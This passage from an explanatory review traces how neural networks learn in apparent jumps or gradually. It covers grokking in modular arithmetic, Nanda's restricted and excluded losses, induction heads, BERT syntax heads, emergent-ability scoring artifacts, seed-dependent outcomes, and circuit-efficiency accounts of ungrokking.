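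Saxe and colleagues describe the result as a race that the fastest pathway wins. The race takes place once, over the course of training, and ends because the winning pathway removes the error that the others would have learned from. In Logan's theory of practice, by contrast, memory and counting race again on every problem.

A slower pathway need not vanish. In an invented example, two pathways can both contribute to a pattern of strength 1. Each grows in proportion to its own strength and to the remaining error, but one learns twice as fast. If both start at 0.001, the faster one ends up supplying 97% of the pattern. If both start at 0.1, it supplies only 73%. In both cases the slower pathway stops growing but never declines, which fits neither discrete replacement nor overlapping waves.

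In the experiments, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training paired each input channel with about 40% of the output channels. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with two sets of real images, which they rotated or otherwise transformed to create the channels. Starting weights mattered here too. Networks with large starting weights fitted the training data but failed on new combinations, because their random initial connections were rich enough to fit that data without forming a shared solution.

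The biggest limitation is that the researchers chose the gates in advance, whereas an ordinary network has to develop its own. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) addressed this by studying ReLU networks, a standard type in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative and so acts as its own gate. They used a task with two possible solutions, one that separates the two classes with a single flat boundary and one that treats each of the four examples separately. For each solution, they worked out how fast a gated network built for it would learn. At every setting they tried, the ReLU network's loss followed the curve of whichever gated network learned faster. The ReLU network adopted the more complicated solution when it was faster to learn, even where the flat boundary would still have worked. The analysis still assumes that the weights line up with patterns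 in the data, and it covers only a few small tasks.

The order in which a network learns patterns also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon evens out the size of the updates across patterns. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns all patterns simultaneously and at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first and learning no longer happens in steps.

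They also trained an image network on handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position indicated the label. To see which clue the network relied on, they tested it on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. Under gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for a long time before the pixel gained influence, and shape still dominated at the end. Under Muon, the pixel gained influence earlier and came to dominate.

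Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the channel experiment with seven input and seven output channels, training each input with only two outputs. Gradient descent found the shared solution, even though two of seven is below the earlier 40% threshold. The simplified Muon memorized each trained combination separately and failed on the rest. Both fitted the training data perfectly, so the final training loss did not show that they had reached different solutions.

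## 2022 to 2023: Grokking and the discovery of gradual change beneath a sudden jump

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported a late and seemingly abrupt change in a network's answers that looked like a clear case of one strategy replacing another. A year later, Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a similar network and found gradual change underlying the jump.

### The network that kept training

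The discovery was partly an accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a member of the OpenAI team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Researchers usually stop once a network has memorized its training data and its loss on new data starts to rise. This network had trained long past that point, and when the team checked it again, it was solving problems that were not in its training data. The team called this grokking, a word science-fiction author Robert Heinlein coined for very thorough understanding.

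In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on part of a table of results for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number was entered as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the equations alone that 4 comes after 3. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

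In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from a random half of the equations and was tested on the other half. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it had very little success before step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million steps. In between, its test loss rose for a long time before it fell.

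The length of the wait depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when 25 to 30% of the entries were used for training, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. On some tables, the network memorized the training entries but never learned to predict new ones. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed on new entries even after training on 95% of the table.

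### Why it looked like a replacement

At first the network answered the training equations correctly and the rest only at chance level, and later it answered all of them correctly. Training accuracy didn't show what happened in between, because both strategies fit the training equations. Nanda and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's proposal that the network might drift at random among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, until it reaches one that generalizes. In that case, there would be no progress to find before the jump.

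The plot makes the rise look a little more sudden than it was, because Power and colleagues drew training time on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps looks no longer than the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000. The rise took up about nine tenths of the steps in the run.

There was also early evidence that sudden jumps were not due to luck. Barak (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied networks that had to tell whether a few relevant digits among many irrelevant ones contained an odd number of 1s. Accuracy jumped abruptly, but a mathematical analysis showed that training had been strengthening the right solution all along. This progress was not visible in the loss or the error rate.

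In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues examined how a transformer arranged numbers internally as it learned modular addition. After 1,000 steps, it had fitted the training data but got only 10% of new sums right, and the numbers had no visible order. After 20,000 steps, it got every sum right and the numbers formed a circle. This links the circle to learning the rule for modular addition, but the two snapshots are too far apart to show whether the circle formed before the answers improved or at the same time.

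### How the network adds

To settle that, Nanda and colleagues first worked out exactly what a grokked network does. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, to add numbers modulo 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. They applied strong weight decay and trained for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs. Accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

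The finished network treats numbers as angles. Its algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock, has four steps:

1. The network turns each input, a and b, into the cosine and sine of an angle, wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w(a + b).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
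4. The network does this at five frequencies in parallel (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on standard trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

cos(x − y) = cos x · cos y + sin x · sin y

A clock face is small enough to work through by hand, so take three hours after ten o'clock again. With 12 numbers on the circle, each number is worth 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities then give

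cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. To score candidate 1, the network multiplies the two cosines and the two sines and adds the products: 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Candidate 2 is at 60° and gets 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87.

So the right answer wins, but only just. A second frequency helps. Suppose that each number is also worth 150° on another circle:

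| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per number | Score at 150° per number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer has grown from 0.13 to 1. In Nanda's network, frequency 14 alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and a wrong answer 8 away from it a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990.

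Several tests support this account of the algorithm. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six appear strongly in the weights that encode the inputs, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in output. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' outputs with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the directions that carry the five frequencies from the neurons to the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

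### Two measures for two mechanisms

Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of the work these frequencies were already doing. They split the logits at each checkpoint into waves and defined two losses:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies remain, along with a constant.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are missing and everything else remains.

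Restricted loss isolates the generalizing circuit. It falls when that circuit could produce the right answers by itself, even if something else in the network overrides its output. Excluded loss isolates memorization, assuming that memorized answers have no regular pattern and so spread thinly over all frequencies. The logits contain 12,769 possible waves in the two inputs, and the key frequencies account for about 20 of them. If memorized answers were spread evenly, removing those 20 waves would remove less than 0.2% of their variance. A network that has memorized its training data therefore keeps a low excluded loss, while one that relies on the rule has a high excluded loss because the rule depends on the key frequencies.

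A hypothetical example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose that, for a new sum, the rule adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, while leftover memorization adds 4 to the logit of a wrong one. The full network gets the sum wrong, but the restricted network gets it right. If the memorization term then shrinks from 4 to 2, the full network also gets the sum right, although the rule has not improved.

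### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The two measures, together with the total size of the weights, divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls smoothly |
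| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

During the first phase, the network fitted its training data without using the key frequencies. Excluded loss rose over the next 8,000 epochs, which shows that the network was shifting from memorized answers to the rule even on training sums. Excluded loss was levelling off by the time performance on new sums jumped, so most of this shift was over. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to the rule needing smaller weights to reach the same training loss.

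During training, the key frequencies alone also gave better accuracy on new sums than the full network did. The network had therefore learned to generalize while its other components were still interfering with its answers, which rules out a chance discovery of the rule at the moment of the jump.

These researchers could measure the gradual change behind a sudden jump, which Siegler could only infer in children. For 8,000 epochs, two mechanisms contributed to the same answers and their shares shifted smoothly, as the overlapping-waves view would predict. The end of the run fits replacement better, because the memorized solution disappeared. The run also had only two strategies and one crossing, so it can't show whether a longer series of strategies would behave the same way.

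The gradual change inside the network also sped up during cleanup, when the weights shrank sharply and quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this happened because each part of a circuit becomes more useful as the others improve, which is much like the explanation McClelland and Jenkins gave for the acceleration in the balance-scale network.

This would also account for jumps that have nothing to do with memorization. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with freshly drawn sums at every step, so it almost never saw a sum twice and gained nothing from memorizing. Its training and test losses fell together, but in steps, as the network learned the digits of the answer at different times. When the researchers limited the training data to 700 sums, the network memorized them first and then grokked. Cleanup can therefore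 explain why success on new examples comes so late, but a steep rise can happen without it.

Some physicists think the jump is also abrupt inside the network. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare it to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing. In their theory, as summarized in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), memorizing and generalizing are competing stable states. Longer training or stronger regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) can change which is more stable, and the network then jumps from one to the other. The theory allows for mixed states, and each training step is still small, so it agrees with Nanda's account about coexistence. But it predicts a discontinuous jump in a measure of the network's internal state,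 whereas restricted and excluded loss change continuously.

### How much depends on the set-up

The long overlap between memorizing and generalizing appears only under some conditions. Nanda's networks grokked when they were trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalized at once, and with 20% or less they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Changing the modulus had similar effects. With a modulus of 53, the networks only memorized under the usual weight decay, but they generalized when the researchers made it five times as strong. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the pairs is a much larger number of examples, they learned the rule immediately. Pearce and colleagues also found settings in which a network began to generalize, switched to memorizing and then switched back.

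Without weight decay or some other regularization, Nanda's networks never grokked, and their excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no generalizing circuit formed. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

Grokking doesn't always require weight decay, however. Power and colleagues turned it off in their division run, to show how late generalization can come. In other experiments, they found that adding it more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most alternatives. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then abruptly stops. The computer's limited precision causes rounding errors when logits are turned into probabilities, and these errors wipe out the learning signal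 from many examples. Cleanup driven by weight decay is probably only one of the ways grokking happens.

All of these networks are tiny compared with language models. Researchers later found that language models also encode numbers partly as waves. But Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models do much harder tasks, using more and bigger circuits. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything that networks now do.

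### Measuring progress without knowing the answer

The two measures also depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have used restricted loss to predict the jump, because the key frequencies weren't known until training was over. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar curves when they computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value. This method doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but researchers still have to know that the solution consists of waves.

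Researchers often don't know what solution a network has learned. Quanta reports that only about 40% of the algorithms that Ziming Liu and colleagues found in networks trained on modular arithmetic were versions of the Clock or the Pizza. The researchers could not decipher the rest.

Choosing the frequencies in hindsight can also miss strategies. If a network used some other frequency for a while and then dropped it, restricted loss would leave that frequency out and excluded loss would count it as memorization. The two mechanisms may also overlap. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking in three stages. The network first memorizes using imperfect waves, and weight decay then removes the noise and refines the waves over two further stages. If so, part of the generalizing solution develops from the memorizing one, and sorting the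 logits by frequency does not fully separate them.

More recent measures avoid some of these problems. Those in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) revealed hidden progress on several tasks without any analysis of the task's structure, though they give less information about which algorithm is forming. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a particularly simple test: they took the hidden neurons as they were at a given checkpoint, fitted new output weights to the training pairs alone, and checked how well the combination handled new sums. They never put the new weights into the network itself.

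They ran this test on 20 networks that added numbers modulo 31. From update 4,500 to 12,000, a period they had chosen in advance, every network kept a perfect training score and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over that period, accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%. With the refitted output weights, it reached 90% more than 3,000 updates earlier. The hidden neurons could therefore support the rule well before the network's own output weights used them properly, and the test required no knowledge of the final algorithm. They trained the networks with an unusual optimizer, related to Muon, that takes steps of a fixed length however weak the learning signal is. It can keep changing the weights when ordinary gradient descent would have nearly stopped, so the delay may look different under standard training.

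## 2022 to 2025: Whether sudden jumps lie in the network or in the measurement

In Nanda's grokking network, accuracy jumped while the mechanism behind it changed gradually. In some language models, however, researchers have reported that internal structure seems to appear abruptly. How abrupt these changes look depends partly on how researchers score the answers, how often they save checkpoints and how many training runs they combine.

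### Induction heads

Most language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They can also pick up patterns from the text they are given without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

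In transformers with more than one layer, this gap widened abruptly. It was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A gap of 0.4 means the probability of the right token is typically about 50% higher late in the text than early on. The gap then stayed the same for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

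A type of attention head called an induction head formed in the same period. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Dursleys", which the model reads as "Durs" and "leys", and "Durs" then comes up again:

1. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of the first "leys" carries the information that "Durs" came before.
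2. The induction head, in a later layer, finds that position and raises the logit for "leys".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is not a stored table of common phrases. It also produces characteristic errors. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

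Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer transformers normally can't form them, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could match on the preceding token, one-layer models gained in-context learning too, and deeper models gained it earlier than before. From the start of the jump to the end of training, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

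The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and comes from only 15 checkpoints per run. The constant gap after the jump also doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. Loss on the 50th token kept falling, and it is harder to lower an already low loss by a further 0.4, so other mechanisms may have contributed.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined the older mechanism in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers. By the end, this direct contribution had almost disappeared, as discrete replacement predicts. Cutting the heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

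Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and found that movement along three directions in the space of possible weights accounted for an induction head's appearance. The time before the head appeared was predictable and grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the wait.

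### Attention to syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two abrupt changes, one after the other, in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, the grammatically related words "builds" and "ugly" help predict "nests". Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in such relations. The researchers measured this specialization by choosing the best head for each type of relation and checking how often it attended most strongly to the right word.

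Between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. At the start of the fall, the heads' score for syntax rose sharply and then levelled off. The loss continued to fall, and a little later the model improved sharply on a grammar test. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". In each pair, the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

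To find out whether the grammar depended on the syntax heads, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These were the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each:

| Attention to syntax | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
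| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing it throughout training prevented the sharp improvement in grammar and exposed a competing strategy. The loss began to drop steeply at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than in normal training. At that point the model began using long stretches of context better, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on the meaning of words across the passage instead of on local grammar.

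The two strategies could interfere with each other. After a brief suppression ended, the syntax heads appeared sooner and more strongly, though the benefit to the loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps. If suppression continued well after the competing strategy appeared, attention to syntax never rose suddenly. This resembles the race between pathways in linear networks more than it does overlapping waves, in which a later strategy can still join an earlier one.

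The case for the syntax heads depends on these interventions. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with higher syntax scores did no better on the grammar test. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty may have affected some closely related structure instead of the one they measured.

### How a score can create a jump

Both studies appeared during a dispute about "emergent abilities", which are absent in small language models but present in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. Their argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model during training.

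Suppose a network writes a five-digit answer and has ten possible choices for each digit. The right digit's logit leads the other nine, which are equal, by an amount d. The probability of the right digit is then

p = e^d / (e^d + 9)

If the network gives each correct digit of a five-digit answer probability p, samples each digit from its probabilities, and makes errors in different digits independently, the chance that all five are right is p⁵.

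| Lead in logits | Probability of one right digit | Chance of five right digits | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The lead rises by the same amount with each row, but a researcher who counts only fully correct answers sees almost no progress in the first third of the rise, then a jump. The jump is even sharper if the network always picks the digit with the highest logit, because every answer becomes correct as soon as the lead exceeds zero.

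Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family of models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. Small test sets made the jump look sharper, because a model that gets 2% of sums right will score zero on a test of 20 sums about two thirds of the time. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

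More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately by changing the score. Larger image networks reproduced pictures with steadily smaller errors, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a picture counted as reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff.

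Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an illusion, and later work found some that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Performance rose sharply once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the right choice or the squared error of the probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script still show discontinuities. It also criticises the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps in BIG-Bench, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four models of increasing size would fall far short of it.

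Chen and colleagues tested their own result in the same way, replacing the syntax score with the amount of attention on the right word and the grammar score with the relative probability of the right sentence. Both new measures still rose abruptly. The jumps also remained when the researchers plotted them against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of steps, so faster movement of the weights at that point did not cause them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* likewise reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed at the same moment.

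Even among continuous scores, the choice of score affects the shape of the curve. In the table, the lead in logits rises steadily, but the probability of a right digit rises by 0.35, then 0.41, then 0.12. Counting wrong digits also doesn't always reflect how close an answer is, since 1999 is only one away from 2000 but has all four digits wrong.

### How an average can hide jumps

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer gradual learning from a smooth loss curve. Suppose a network learns 100 skills, one every 1,000 training steps, and each contributes 1% of the avoidable loss. It learns each skill in a single step, but the total loss falls in a hundred tiny drops that look like a straight line on any ordinary plot. Boom's point about groups of children who each switch overnight also applies to the skills of one network.

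In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that language modelling might really be like this. In their quantization model, as Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the data consist of discrete subtasks, or quanta, and larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs several quanta becomes possible only once a network has learned them all, so an ability could appear suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

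The smooth curve can also be close to a power law instead of a straight line. If the second most common skill matters a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth as much, and so on, a network that learns them in order has about 5.8% of the avoidable loss left after ten skills and 0.6% after a hundred, so learning ten times as many skills leaves about a tenth as much avoidable loss. Researchers observe this kind of regular curve when they train larger models on more data.

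Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they suppressed attention to syntax. The model's ability to use context improved in a series of jumps, starting with the longest stretches of text and moving to shorter ones, but the total loss declined smoothly after its initial drop. The induction-head jump is unusual because it is large enough to show up in the total loss. Olsson and colleagues note that a change such as learning arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

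### Runs that end in different places

Averaging over several training runs raises a further problem, because runs can differ even when the network and the data are the same. The random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can determine what a network learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs doing well, another doing badly, and few in between.

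As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. Zhao and colleagues could therefore choose some seeds that showed steady improvement with size and others that showed a jump. The runs still fell into clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of the answer. For these tasks, they reject both the idea that jumps come only from scoring and the idea that an ability becomes available to every model at one particular size.

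There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier than the usual jump. No runs succeeded until the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width instead. Successful runs then appeared suddenly, though most still failed.

The same study tested which of two rules models use to turn statements into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" In simple sentences, a rule based only on word order gives the same result. The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but in the test the grammatical rule would score 100% and the word-order rule 0%. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which indicates that they applied neither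 rule consistently.

An average over the six-layer runs would suggest mixed strategies, even though nearly every network had settled on one. This is the same kind of error Siegler found in averaged solution times. The three-layer result suggests that a mixture can also exist within a single network, perhaps partly because the network has too little capacity to learn either rule fully. But these results are from the end of training, and a network that ends at 100% may have mixed the two rules for a long time beforehand.

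### Finding stages by assuming them

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared whole training runs instead of endpoints. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks and computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states with their own typical statistics, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They chose the number of states by balancing the fit to held-out runs against a penalty for extra states.

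For Nanda's modular-addition task, the method found six states and three routes out of the first:

| Route out of the first state | Runs | Average epochs to reach 90% on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the state where the network generalizes | 2 | 1,810 |
| Through one slower state | 34 | 2,950 |
| Through a different state, then the slower one | 4 | 5,450 |

Hu and colleagues use the term "detours" for optional states associated with slower learning. The detours disappeared when they trained the network in smaller batches and added a layer that keeps its internal signals at a steady scale. All runs then followed one route, and the network learned the task about 30 times faster.

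But the states themselves are poor evidence that training has stages, because the method can divide steady change into states too. Hu and colleagues also fitted it to an image network whose training they describe as smooth and hardly affected by the seed, and it found five states. All 40 runs passed through them in the same order, and the average size of the weights grew by a similar amount at each transition, between 0.64 and 0.80 standard deviations.

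If a quantity rises evenly from 0 to 100, five states centred on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 describe it much better than one state centred on 50. The method will therefore choose several states, even though the quantity doesn't jump at the borders between them. Schapiro and McClelland raised the same objection to using latent classes to look for stages in children.

The points where training runs diverge are more informative, because steady improvement alone would not explain why runs take different routes. In modular addition, the time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long it took to learn. Part of that fit is automatic, since a slow run must spend longer in the states that precede success. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes discrete states, and suggest relaxing that assumption.

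The formula that Chen and colleagues used to date their jumps needs similar care. For a measure f, it selects the time t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is where the curve bends upwards most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The formula can locate a jump but can't establish that there is one.

*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) describes training without dividing it into discrete states. It breaks the changes between checkpoints into modes, directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions, and tracks how much each mode contributes over time. On a small task that requires induction, blocking the leading modes during training reduced accuracy on new examples, while comparable interventions on other directions did not. This method is also biased, because it describes every change as a sum of modes,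 and modes can overlap in time even when strategies do not. The modes also depend on which checkpoints the researcher saved.

### Checks for telling the two apart

No single plot can rule out all these errors, but a few inexpensive checks catch most of them:

- Score answers on more than one continuous scale as well as right or wrong. A jump that appears only in the all-or-nothing score probably comes from the scoring.
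- Plot single items before averaging. The curves for "leys" and "Potter" moved in opposite directions during the induction-head jump, so an average of the two would hide part of the change.
- Plot single runs, and train enough of them. Only two of Hu's 40 modular-addition runs took the fastest route. Someone who picked three of the 40 at random would miss both about 85% of the time.
- Save checkpoints close together around the change. If they are 5,000 steps apart, a change that takes ten steps can look the same as one that takes 4,000. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether normal BERT learned to use short and long contexts at the same moment or in quick succession, because the checkpoints were too far apart.
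- Draw training time on both a linear and a logarithmic axis. A logarithmic axis can make a late rise look too sudden, as in the grokking plot by Power and colleagues. A linear axis can exaggerate early changes instead. In a run of 250 billion tokens, the induction-head jump from 2.5 to 5 billion takes up 1% of a linear axis and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 10 million tokens, it takes up about 7%.

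## 2023 to 2026: Why memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and when both survive

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay removed the memorized answers from their network because the rule needed smaller weights than memorization did. Varma and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of when a network should drop its memorized answers, keep some of them, or go back to memorizing.

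### Circuit efficiency

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). More efficient circuits should therefore end up contributing more of the network's total logits.

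In this theory, a network groks if it can form both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, and the generalizing one is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two circuits. Each circuit's strength was the product of two numbers, so training changed each number in proportion to the other, much as in Saxe's linear networks. A circuit whose numbers started very small grew slowly. When the generalizing circuit was slow and needed half the weight norm of the memorizing one, little changed until about step 2,500. Then the generalizing circuit replaced the memorizing one, and the test loss fell. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits could grow equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

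A generalizing circuit is more efficient on large datasets because its rule already covers any new example, while a memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each one. With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be more efficient. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size somewhere in between.

To measure memorization and generalization separately, Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on enough correct sums modulo 113 that more than 95% of the size of their logits came from the rule's waves. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing networks did not. The weight size needed varied widely between random seeds, and a few memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the generalizing ones.

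### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If dataset size affects which circuit is more efficient, a network that has grokked should return to memorizing when its training set shrinks enough. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so ungrokking differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn something new.

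The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the drop occurred. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Most of the nine other tasks tested gave the same result. Ungrokking shows that a network can switch from the rule to memorizing, as well as the reverse. It doesn't show that old memorized answers had survived unused, because these networks started with the full table and may never have relied on memorizing.

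In theory, near the critical dataset size, either one circuit can dominate or both can persist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, a result the researchers called semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule. If so, some of these mixtures are long-lived but temporary, and they involve more than two circuits.

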